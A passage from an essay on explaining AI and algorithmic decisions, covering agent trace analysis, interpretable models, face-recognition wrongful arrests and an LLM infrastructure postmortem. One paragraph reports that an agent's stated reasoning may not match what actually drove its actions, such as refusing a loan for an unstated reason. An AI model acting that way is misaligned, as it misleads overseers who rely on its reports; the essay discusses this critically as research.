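where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is the action it takes and o is what it observes as a result. An early mistake can cause a failure many steps later, so explaining the last output alone may miss the cause.

Chaduvula and colleagues compared feature attribution with an analysis of traces. They began with an ordinary classification task, sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT jobs. They made small changes to the texts and checked whether the attribution methods still ranked the same words as important. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, was 0.86 for a simple model based on word frequencies and only 0.61 for a small neural network. The simpler model's explanations were fairly stable, but they could still be wrong.

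They then studied agents on two sets of tasks. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini handled 50 customer-service requests, such as rebooking or cancelling flights. In AssistantBench, an agent built on GPT-4.1 attempted 33 tasks that required searching the web. GPT-5 read each run's trace without being told whether the run had succeeded and marked violations of six rules, which the paper calls rubrics. The airline results were as follows.

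| What GPT-5 marked as a violation | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that didn't fit the user's goal | 63% | 42% |
| Failure to notice or recover from an error | 68% | 68% |
| Losing track of the state of the task | 53% | 19% |
| Invalid use of a tool | 32% | 45% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | 26% | 29% |
| Departing from a coherent plan | 21% | 13% |

Losing track of the state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. For example, an agent might keep working with a flight that the customer had already rejected. Agents that lost track of the state succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others. Invalid tool use was more common in successful runs, possibly because agents could recover from it.

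The 2.7 figure is uncertain because it rests on few runs. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. If GPT-5 had classified four runs differently, giving 8 of 19 and 8 of 31, the ratio would be only 1.6. The pattern also didn't appear in AssistantBench, where losing track of the state was slightly less common in failed runs, but only two AssistantBench runs succeeded, so that comparison is weak evidence either way. Both agents used models from early 2025, and newer ones may fail differently.

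To test attribution on the airline runs, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each run to six yes-or-no values, one for each rule. They trained a simple model to predict success from these values and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked fit with the user's goal as most important, followed by tracking the state and valid tool use. This ranking shows which violations helped predict the outcome across the 50 runs. It couldn't identify the step at which a particular booking went wrong, the assumptions the agent was acting on at that point or the tool result it had failed to use, although the trace contained this information.

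The comparison was uneven because reducing a run to six values removed the order of events before SHAP was applied. No method could have found the faulty step from those values alone. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that attribution can be informative for a single step if the analyst also knows which actions were available and what information the agent had. Their experiment therefore shows that explaining an agent's failure requires the trace, but it does not show that attribution is useless once an analyst has the trace.

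### Turning a trace into an explanation

A trace can be too long for most people to read. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that turns a trace into a step-by-step report and then into a short explanation in plain language.

The software first breaks the user's goal into separate requirements. For a loan, one requirement might be to establish the applicant's monthly income. At each step, the software gives every requirement three yes-or-no marks: whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled, whether the agent's own notes or inputs support that, and whether outside information, such as a tool's output, supports it. If the agent calculates affordable repayments before it has any information about income, the software labels the step "ungrounded". If the bank statement has supplied the income but the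 agent keeps looking for it, the software labels the step "missed external evidence".

An LLM proposes the marks, and each "yes" must point to a specific place in the trace. A conventional program then rejects any "yes" that points to an entry that is missing or of the wrong kind. Another LLM call writes the explanation and may use only what the finished report contains.

Vineis and colleagues ran the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions from two public tests. To check the reports, human annotators prepared their own for 32 of these traces. Fidelity was the share of entries in the human report that the method reproduced exactly. The method scored 0.816 on average. When the same LLM received the trace and the report format in a single prompt, it scored 0.061, and 74% of its reports scored zero.

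People also preferred the new method's explanations to those the LLM wrote directly from the trace. On 26 traces with both kinds, they rated the new method's higher overall 22 times and the two equal four times. They judged 46% of the direct explanations unfaithful to the trace. The LLM failed to produce a direct explanation for 99 of the 548 traces, with up to 20 attempts each, while the new method never failed.

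The advantage might be smaller with a stronger LLM than the lightweight Google model used, since a stronger one might cope better with a long trace in a single prompt. The human reports also covered only 12 different questions. But the results show that an operator can't simply give a log to an LLM and trust its summary.

Vineis and colleagues' results also raise doubts about using LLMs as judges. They asked a different LLM to rate the explanations, and in one sample it gave a positive overall rating to 83% of the direct ones, while people approved of only 22%. It detected unfaithful explanations much better when it could compare them with the structured report, catching 14 of the 16 that people had identified. GPT-5's marks in the airline study could contain similar errors, although marking a trace against fixed rules is a different task from rating an explanation.

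### What happened and why the model did it

The main objection to this view is that a log can show what happened without showing why the model produced its output. In the earlier case where the LLM gave "refuse" a probability of 95%, the applicant could not learn from even complete and correct records which facts in her file led to that figure.

Logging every value inside the network wouldn't help, since hardly anyone could understand the log. Agents' traces often include written reasoning that people can read, but Chaduvula and colleagues warn that it may not match what drove the agent's behaviour. They recommend comparing each stated intention with the action that followed. This would catch an agent that says it will check a bank statement and doesn't, but not one that checks the statement and then refuses the loan for a reason it never mentions.

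Vineis and colleagues avoid this problem by making a more modest claim. In their report, the statement that an agent treated the applicant's income as settled describes the agent's next action, not its internal computation. The method also doesn't assess whether the agent's final answer is correct.

Supporters of reconstruction can reply that further investigation depends on records. An attribution graph describes a model's computation for a single prompt, and a counterfactual test begins with the application as the system received it. Without the recorded prompt and the right version of the model, researchers would be explaining a different case. Records can also show that the model doesn't need explaining, for instance because the debt rule caused the refusal. This is a good reason to start with the records, but supporters who give it accept that records alone sometimes can't complete the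 explanation.

*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) makes the separate criticism that traced records show how things relate to one another but don't settle whether one justified another. A log can link a refusal to a paragraph of the lender's credit policy even if the paragraph didn't support the refusal.

### Gaps, evasion and cost

Records can also be incomplete or false. Vineis and colleagues state that their method can explain only what the trace contains. Its average fidelity was 0.90 and 0.84 for the two agents they built, but 0.64 for a third agent whose published traces didn't show its tool calls explicitly. This may have contributed to the lower score, though the agents also differed in other ways.

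Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems at work. Of these, 87% said their organization automatically recorded information about its system, and 47% said it also kept some records by hand. Problems with the records, such as missing details and inconsistencies, had come up at 16% of the organizations. Twenty-three respondents said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

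*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes append-only storage, which lets people add entries but not alter old ones. This would expose a change that was later reversed, because both the change and its reversal would stay on record. Append-only storage can't correct an entry that was false from the start or show how carefully somebody made a judgement. A police force could log how many seconds an operator spent on each candidate's photograph, but the number wouldn't prove that the operator had compared the faces.

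Logging of this kind also monitors the staff, who may adapt to it. Chappidi and colleagues describe employers that recorded when workers used their badges to enter the office. Some workers responded by coming in only briefly, and Amazon then set a minimum visit of two hours. An operator who knows that the system times each comparison might leave every photograph on the screen for longer. But of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organization, 50 considered the changes positive, and one reported that staff had become more careful with customers' details.

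Privacy is a harder problem because a detailed record of one person's case often includes other people. Police in England and Wales make 25,000 face searches a month. If each search returned a full list of 200 candidates, complete records would add five million entries a month, nearly all about people who had nothing to do with the crime. The police could store reference numbers instead of copies of the photographs and restrict who can look them up, but the entries would still link innocent people to criminal investigations. Chappidi and colleagues asked about barriers to automatic recording, and the most common answer, given by ten respondents, was privacy and consent law. Only 18% of all respondents worried that somebody might reuse their records for another purpose.

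An operator can reduce cost and privacy risk by storing less, but then it cannot answer some questions. A lender that saved full records only for refusals could not show a rejected applicant why somebody with similar finances got a loan. If the operator deletes records after a fixed period, they may be gone before an affected person knows to ask for them. A refused applicant can ask as soon as the letter arrives, but a man whose photograph appeared in a list of police candidates may not find out for years, or ever.

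## The views that call for simpler models or for justification instead

When an LLM's answer leads to a refusal, the lender's records show that it did, but not why the LLM gave that answer. Some researchers conclude that lenders shouldn't use models whose answers they can't explain. Others doubt that applicants need an explanation of the model at all, and would prefer evidence that the system is reliable or a justification, meaning reasons why the decision was right.

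### A model that is its own explanation

Rudin wants developers to stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions such as parole. She objects in particular to building a second, simpler model to explain the first. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If an explanation matched a model's calculations completely, people could use the explanation and wouldn't need the original model.
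2. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and people can't be sure which.
3. For most high-stakes decisions, developers can build a model that people understand and that is just as accurate.
4. Developers should therefore build that model instead of explaining a black box.

An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. An operator could catch these errors by running the model and its explanation on the same case, but the two can also give the same answer for different reasons. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a reoffending score with a secret formula, with a simple model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin considers this inference a mistake because age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

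The argument depends most on the third premise. Rudin's best-known evidence is a list of rules for predicting whether somebody will be arrested within two years of release:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
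- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It searches for the list that minimizes

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point, so a fourth rule that corrected six more cases in every thousand would not be worth adding.

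On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS have similar error rates. Typing errors are also less likely to affect the list. If each entry had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 3% of people would have an error in the three entries the list uses (age, sex and number of offences), compared with 73% for the 130 entries that COMPAS needs.

This comparison shows that a secret formula was no more accurate than a public one, but it reveals little about neural networks. Rudin herself says that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if its owner published it.

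Two of Rudin's other cases are more relevant. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won a prize. She reports that black boxes performed no better on FICO's data. She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more from understanding its models, because it could then find and correct problems in the data.

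Rudin offers a theory, not a proof, of why such results occur. A limited amount of data is usually not enough to identify one best model, and many different models therefore come close to the highest accuracy. The larger this group, which she calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a model that people can understand.

The FICO and grid projects used data with meaningful entries, such as debts or the age of a cable. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that many real problems are too complicated for models that need no explanation. Even simple models can need some explaining, according to *No silver bullet*, because the steps that lead to an answer can include irrelevant conditions. For a woman of 45 with five prior offences, the three-rule list predicts arrest after checking that she isn't a young man and isn't aged 21 to 23 with two or three offences. Neither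 check matters, since the list predicts arrest for anybody with more than three offences. A person can spot this in a list of three rules, but would struggle with a list of 200.

### A face match made of patches

Rudin accepts that short rules don't suit photographs, and points instead to networks that compare parts of an image with typical examples from their training data. A network that identifies birds might compare a bird's head and throat with those of a known sparrow and add up the similarities. This works only for categories in the training data, but a face-recognition system has to compare people it has never seen.

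Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, found another way to build a comparison out of parts. Their network, RRFNet, receives a face image of 112 by 112 pixels. One version cuts it into 33 overlapping patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and another into five patches of 56 by 56. The network turns each patch into 512 numbers without seeing the rest of the face, and the average of these lists is the face's embedding. The cosine similarity of two faces is then

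sim(A, B) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ·bⱼ / ( ‖Σᵢ aᵢ‖ ‖Σⱼ bⱼ‖ )

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the lists for patch i of one face and patch j of the other. The top of the fraction is a sum over every pair of patches, so each pair makes an exact contribution to the score. With 33 patches per face, there are 33 × 33 = 1,089 pairs.

Suppose there are only two patches, one for the eyes and one for the mouth. The dot product is 0.7 for the two pairs of eyes, 0.3 for the two mouths, and 0.1 for each of the two mixed pairs of eyes and mouth. These add up to 1.2, so if the denominator is 2, the similarity is 0.60. The eyes contribute 0.35 of this, the mouths 0.15, and the mixed pairs 0.05 each.

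Ozturk and colleagues compared RRFNet with three leading networks, training all of them on the same photographs. In each test, the networks had to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The table gives the best version of RRFNet for each patch size.

| Network | Average accuracy on seven tests | Accuracy on Hadrian, a test with varied facial hair |
|---|---|---|
| RRFNet, large patches | 95.7% | 96.5% |
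| AdaFace | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| RRFNet, small patches | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| ArcFace | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| KP-RPE | 94.5% | 90.7% |

These results support Rudin's third premise in a field where one might have expected it to fail. But RRFNet's lead is small, and about two thirds of its advantage over ArcFace comes from Hadrian alone. Training RRFNet took 49 hours with large patches and 81 with small ones, compared with 17 for ArcFace.

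RRFNet produces explanations faster than xFace, one method for making saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that mattered to an ordinary network. xFace has to run the network 2,260 times for a single map, which took 61 seconds on an ordinary processor. RRFNet produces its map as part of the comparison, in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

RRFNet's map explains only part of the score. Rudin complains that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In her example, a picture of a dog gets almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "flute". RRFNet's map gives more information, because its values add up to the actual score. But a deep network still turns each patch into 512 unlabeled numbers, so a high similarity between two eye patches could come from the shape of the eyes, the glasses or the lighting. The more accurate version of RRFNet also gives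 a coarser explanation, because each of its patches covers a quarter of the image.

The pairs can be hard to interpret too. When two photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild showed the same person, only 46% of the small patches in one were most similar to the patch in the same position in the other. On a test that compared faces seen from different angles, the figure was 20%.

The patches also can't explain the rest of the deployed system, such as the choice of threshold, the source of the probe image or the operator's judgement. The map could help the operator, for instance by showing that much of the similarity came from a patch of background.

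### Could an LLM work this way?

RRFNet can divide its score among patches because it processes each one separately. An LLM that processed each sentence of a loan file separately and averaged the results could divide its score in the same way, but it couldn't compare a salary on the first page with debts on the third, or detect that a later letter corrected an earlier one. Attention makes such connections possible, but it also prevents a simple division of the answer among the sentences.

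Savulescu, Babic and Cohen welcome simple, understandable models where developers can build them, but say that such models are difficult to build for data such as text and images. RRFNet shows that it is possible for one image task. None of Rudin's examples involves a model that writes or interprets free text, so they don't show that a simple model could replace an LLM.

However, a lender may not need the LLM to make the decision. It could use the LLM to extract income, debts and missed payments from the applicant's documents, and pass the figures to an additive model like the one in the FICO contest. Anyone could then check the figures against the documents and see how each one affected the result. The LLM could still misread a bank statement, but that error is much easier to detect than a hidden reason for a refusal. This would not suit decisions that depend on judging the text itself,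 such as whether an applicant's letter gives a good reason for a missed payment.

### Testing instead of explaining

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should value accuracy over explanation, a position that *“Just” accuracy?* summarizes before arguing against it. His case comes down to this:

1. Doctors often can't explain why a treatment works. They have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century without being sure of its mechanism.
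2. When people know so little about causes, careful testing is better evidence than a plausible theory. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because of a theory about how cancer returns, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.
3. A hospital that chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to understand will harm some patients.
4. Hospitals should therefore demand proof that a system is accurate at a specific task, not an explanation of how it works.

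London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If Rudin is right that simple models are usually as accurate as complex ones, hospitals seldom have to choose between simplicity and accuracy, and London's argument applies to the cases where they do.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate black boxes, and that a very accurate system won't help patients if their doctors ignore it. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors owe patients an explanation as part of respectful care, even when the results are reliable. He would allow black boxes only for patients in dire straits, or where the doctor can check the result independently.

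A model's test results may also not hold in other settings. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the cases used to develop it. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, referring to the type of X-ray machine. Such a network could score well in one hospital and fail in another with different equipment. Testing in several hospitals might reveal the drop in accuracy, but somebody would have to examine the model or its inputs to find the cause.

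The main difficulty for London's view is that reliability on average doesn't settle whether one decision was right. In the National Physical Laboratory's results, face-search software set to a threshold of 0.80 returned the right face for 99% of people in the database and a wrong face for 2.7% of people not in it. Suppose the police run 1,000 searches. If 900 of the people they are looking for are in the database, they will get about 891 right faces and three wrong ones. If only 100 are, they will get about 99 right faces and 24 wrong ones. The software is equally reliable in both cases, but the chance that a returned face is wrong rises from about one in 300 to one in five. Even if the police knew this chance, they couldn't tell from it whether a particular man was one of the 24 wrongly returned.

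In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Vallor and Wu (2020) think people implicitly apply reliabilism to machine learning. Reliabilism is the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A model's reliability may justify a doctor in believing its diagnosis, but they argue that decisions with serious moral consequences also need a moral justification.

### Explanation as a means to something else

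Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether there is a black-box problem to solve. People usually want an interpretable model for some other purpose, such as preventing discrimination or justifying a decision. Interpretability may be only one way to achieve these purposes, so Krishnan concludes that researchers should pursue them directly instead of treating interpretability as the problem. For example, a regulator could check for discrimination without examining the model, by comparing how often a lender refuses men and women with similar finances.

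Pedeferri (2021), summarizing Krishnan's paper *Against Interpretability*, also highlights that the path a signal takes through a network causes the output but isn't a reason for it. Krishnan says she hasn't made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

Her advice works best for purposes that concern many people. The regulator's comparison could show that a lender treats women worse in general, but a woman who wants her own loan refusal reversed needs to know whether her sex affected the decision. She needs an explanation of her case, though not necessarily of the model's internals.

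Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, agree with London about testing and with Rudin about after-the-fact explanations. They criticize only explanations of complex models that are meant to win users' trust, and exempt models that are interpretable by design. They argue that a faithful account of a large network is too complicated for its users, while an account simple enough for them leaves out or misrepresents what the network did.

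They also make a logical argument against using a second model to explain the first. If the second model matches the original completely, the original was already understandable and the second is unnecessary. If it doesn't, somebody needs a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on without end.

The first half of the dilemma repeats Rudin's point, but the second half doesn't follow. People use street maps that leave out most of a city without needing a second map to explain the first. They need to know what the map is for and how far they can rely on it, which they can find out by using it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that approximate explanations can improve doctors' working understanding of a system and the accuracy of their decisions. The dilemma is more convincing when the explanation has to establish why a particular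 person got their result, because the approximation may be wrong for that person.

Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts test AI outputs against established knowledge and real results, and certify systems that perform well. They compare this to paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. For AI agents that choose their own tools and steps, they also recommend tamper-proof audit trails. They still support research into models' internals as science, but not as a way to reassure users.

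Lending is harder to test in this way than medicine. A lender can see whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have, which is what a refused applicant cares about. To find out, the lender could approve a random sample of applicants its system would normally refuse, and accept some losses. This would measure how often refusals are mistaken, but it wouldn't show which refusals are mistaken.

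### Justifying the decision

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies the distinction between causes and reasons to credit. Philosophers of science separate the context of discovery, how somebody arrived at an idea, from the context of justification, the grounds for accepting it. A judge's decision may owe something to mood or intuition, but the written judgment has to give reasons based on facts and law. Górski argues as follows:

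1. Technical explanations meet the needs of the people who develop AI.
2. Consumers need knowledge that they can act on to protect their interests.
3. The raw results of explanation methods, or a statement that the lender used AI, don't give them this knowledge.
4. The right to an explanation should therefore include a justification of the decision.

A consumer might learn that being 55 contributed 40% towards a lender's refusal without knowing whether the lender was entitled to consider her age. Górski expects a justification to include the facts of the case, the relevant parts of the law and the contract, and an argument that leads from them to the decision. He supports this view with EU credit law, which gives consumers the right to an explanation of credit assessments.

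He compares a credit score to expert evidence in court. Polish judges rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but they can't justify a judgment merely by saying that an expert reached that conclusion. He thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision merely by citing a score either.

A justification of this kind could have exposed the misread bank statement, because the letter would have had to include the income figure the lender relied on, which a list of weights might omit.

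The proposal's weakness is that a good justification doesn't have to be the real reason for the decision. If the LLM refused an applicant because of her postcode, the lender could still write a legally sound letter citing her low income. Savulescu and colleagues distinguish a motivating reason, which moves somebody to act, from a normative reason, which justifies the act. They think an effective explanation has to provide motivating reasons, and that after-the-fact methods provide normative reasons at most. Babic and Cohen (2024) likewise argue that current methods often can't reveal the actual reasons for an automated decision or support legal or moral judgments such as blame.

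Górski himself points out that a technical explanation may show that a model discriminates by age, and that the consumer can then use this in court. A lender that chose its own justification would have no reason to mention the discrimination.

Muralidharan and Savulescu defend a standard close to Górski's. Under what they call algorithmic justifiability, a system should help people understand why its decision is correct. They argue that this serves fairness and contestability better than transparency does. But an applicant who challenges a decision thinks it may be incorrect, so she needs the information that could count against it as well as the case for it.

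Górski suggests that LLMs could write the justifications from the case file and the results of technical explanation methods. He acknowledges that LLMs can present false information as fact, and proposes supporting them with a layer of logical rules. The rules could reduce factual errors, but they wouldn't ensure that the reasons in the letter were the ones that led to the refusal, because an LLM can write a persuasive argument for a decision it had no part in.

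A lender could remove this gap by refusing loans only under fixed rules and quoting the rule that applied. The letter would then give the actual reason, as Rudin wants, but someone would still have to defend the rule. The Florida list predicts that every man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested again, even after a first offence. A judge who relied on it could tell a 19-year-old man exactly why it classed him as a risk, but would still have to justify treating him differently from a woman with the same age and record.

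## Does understanding the model tell you why a decision was made?

Most of the loan decisions discussed so far were invented. Real incidents are a better test because someone has investigated them and published the findings. There are detailed public records of two wrongful arrests, a period of bad answers from one chatbot, strange political remarks from another, and an error-prone review of government contracts. In each case the records point to particular parts of a deployed system, so we can ask what understanding the model would have added.

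These incidents are all failures that became public because somebody sued, obtained the code or chose to publish an account, so they can't show how often the cause of a decision lies outside the model. But one well-documented case is enough to disprove the claim that understanding the model always explains the decision.

### Robert Williams, ninth on the list

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams outside his home for the theft, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for 30 hours. He had been nowhere near the store. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, his was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face-recognition match.

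Williams's lawsuit produced an unusually full record. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), written for his lawyers, reconstructs the search from police documents and testimony. An analyst at the Michigan State Police chose one of three stills from the store's video. The thief's face was in shadow, turned away from the camera and partly hidden by his cap. King, a biometrics researcher, estimates that the face measured 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him that some software could work with 35 pixels between the eyes if the picture was otherwise nearly ideal.

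The Michigan system accepted the picture. Phillips and Przybocki propose that a system flag any case it was not designed or tested to handle. King writes that commercial face-recognition software can usually do this with a quality filter, but that operators can adjust the filter and in some cases turn it off.

It then ran two matching programs, one from Rank One Computing and an older one from NEC, on about 49 million images, including driving licences, identity cards and arrest photographs. Each program returned 243 candidates, as it always did when it returned any. An expired licence photo of Williams came ninth on Rank One's list. His current licence photo was in the same database but appeared on neither list. The analyst also sent the picture to an FBI system, which returned no candidates. King doesn't know why, but thinks the picture's poor quality is a reasonable explanation.

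People did all the work after that. The analyst picked Williams from the 486 results and recorded the quality of the still as "poor". Of the 13 head and neck features on her form, she marked only five as consistent without noting an obstruction. A supervisor who received only the two photographs approved her choice four minutes later. The report sent to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the report left out the similarity score and the other candidates, and the Detroit police never asked for them.

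A detective then showed a security contractor a line-up of six photographs that included Williams's current licence photo. The contractor had not been in the store and had only watched the same video as the police. The complaint alleges that an officer had already told her about the face-recognition match, and that she compared the six photographs with a still she had brought. A salesperson who had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds never viewed a line-up. In the warrant request, the detective described the search result as "a hit" and, according to the complaint, didn't mention that the contractor was not an eyewitness.

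Cities Today reported that the Detroit police blamed poor investigative work rather than the technology. King was hired by the other side, but he also concluded that "the automatic face recognition did what it was configured to do", which was to find faces with some similarity to the thief's and leave the rest to people.

Nobody has explained why the model ranked the old photograph ninth and left the newer one off the list. A researcher with access to Rank One's network could compare the embeddings of both photographs with that of the still, and might find, for example, that the older photograph and the still had similar lighting. This would help explain why Williams was on the list and another man wasn't, but not why the analyst passed over the eight images above his or why a detective treated ninth place as an identification.

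The missing photograph was also a warning, whether or not anyone could explain its absence. If Williams had been the man in the still, both of his licence photos should have ranked highly, since both were of good quality. King thinks the absence of one should have alerted the police.

The city settled in June 2024, and *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reported that it agreed to pay Williams $300,000. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) lists the main terms. Detroit police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face search and a line-up. They must record the quality of the picture they searched with and how many other photographs of the suspect were in the database but didn't come up. If they charge anybody, the prosecutor gets these records. The police also had to review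 every case since 2017 in which they had used face recognition to obtain a warrant. These terms all change what people do with the results without changing the network.

### The same network and a larger database

The size of the database also matters. Suppose that a network, at a given threshold, wrongly matches one pair of different people in every million comparisons. If p is this rate and N is the number of faces in the database, a search for somebody who isn't there has

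expected false matches = N × p

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The second line assumes that the comparisons are independent of one another.

| Faces in the database | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 49 million | 49 | practically 100% |

A false match is unlikely in the first row and nearly certain in the last two, although the weights, threshold and probe image are the same in every row. To get back to 0.01 expected false matches with 10 million faces, the operator would need a false match rate of one in a billion. That would require a stricter threshold, which would make the system miss more culprits.

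Michigan's search had no effective threshold, so each list would have had 243 entries with any database of more than 243 images. A larger database changes who is on such a list, because the software can find much closer lookalikes among 49 million images than among 10,000.

Line-ups are unreliable when the suspect was chosen for closely resembling the culprit. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) explains why in the case of Robert Dillon, whom Florida police accused of trying to lure a child from a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. A face search selects a man because he resembles the culprit, and the police then fill the line-up with people who resemble that man. He is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, so a witness who picks him is repeating the software's result rather than confirming it. More than half of the 15 known wrongful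 arrests in the US that followed incorrect face-search results involved such a line-up.

Dillon's lawyers also warn against reading a similarity score of 93% as a 93% chance that the software has found the right person. The calculation above shows that the two can differ widely. If a search of 10 million faces returns the culprit and ten lookalikes, only one candidate in 11 is right, even if every score is above 93%. The Florida database that many police forces use had over 38.5 million images in 2022. This reasoning doesn't depend on Dillon's allegations about the officers, which are still before the court.

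### Angela Lipps and the fake identity card

In July 2025, Angela Lipps was arrested in Tennessee on suspicion of bank fraud, at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota, a city she said she had never visited. She spent more than five months in custody. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), her lawyer produced bank records showing that she was making purchases in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and the case was dismissed on Christmas Eve.

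MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) describes the mistake, which came to light three months later. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, were investigating a similar case and ran the photograph from a fake identity card through their own face-recognition software, which led them to Lipps. When they shared the result, Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance photos of the person using the card.

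Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, pointed out that the photograph on a fake card may not show the person carrying it. Even a network that correctly identified the person in the photograph could therefore have led the police to somebody who had nothing to do with the fraud. An account of the network's layers, or of the embeddings that matched, might fully explain the search result without revealing this mistake. To find the mistake, an investigator had to know which picture the police had used for the search.

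The Fargo police took a surprisingly long time to establish what had happened. KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* reports that the department at first named the wrong system, saying its detectives had used a tool from a state intelligence centre. Zibolski learned about the missing surveillance photos only days before his press conference in March 2026, about eight months after the arrest. West Fargo's police had charged nobody in their own case because they didn't think they had enough evidence.

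Fargo's temporary rules address these failures. According to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), only criminal investigators may use face recognition, a unit commander must approve each case and track every submission, and only state or federal bodies may run the searches. Detectives may no longer use another police department's system.

### Three bugs and an unchanged model

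The next case is harder to classify because the symptoms looked like a model getting worse. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of LLMs, began complaining about the quality of its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

| When it began | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Software sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers, at first for 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests |
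| 25 August | A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave unlikely tokens a high probability | Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, and obvious errors in computer code |
| 25–26 August | New code for picking tokens triggered a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip | The likeliest token was sometimes missing from the choices |

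The third bug had a long history. Anthropic's software calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32-bit numbers to save time, so steps that should have picked the same most likely token could pick different ones, and the token could drop out. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the cause. This exposed a different fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

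In the earlier loan example, where "approve" had a probability of 55% and "refuse" 45%, such a bug could remove "approve" from the choices and leave only "refuse". A researcher who studied the weights, or drew an attribution graph on a machine without the bug, would correctly find that the model gave approval the higher probability, but understanding this would make the refusal more puzzling.

To find these bugs, Anthropic's engineers had to understand how sampling works, how chips round numbers and how a compiler rearranges calculations. Most of this knowledge is about the software and hardware that run the weights. They needed to know what the weights had learned mainly for comparison, so they could recognize that Claude would not normally put a Thai word in an English sentence.

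Searching outside the model was also difficult. Anthropic's usual tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs also overlapped and affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints seemed contradictory. According to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had identified the causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

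The findings explain why answers got worse in general, but not why one user got one bad answer. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the first bug sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. A programmer who received a poor answer in that hour would need the record of where the request went to tell whether the bug had affected it. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

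### An edited prompt

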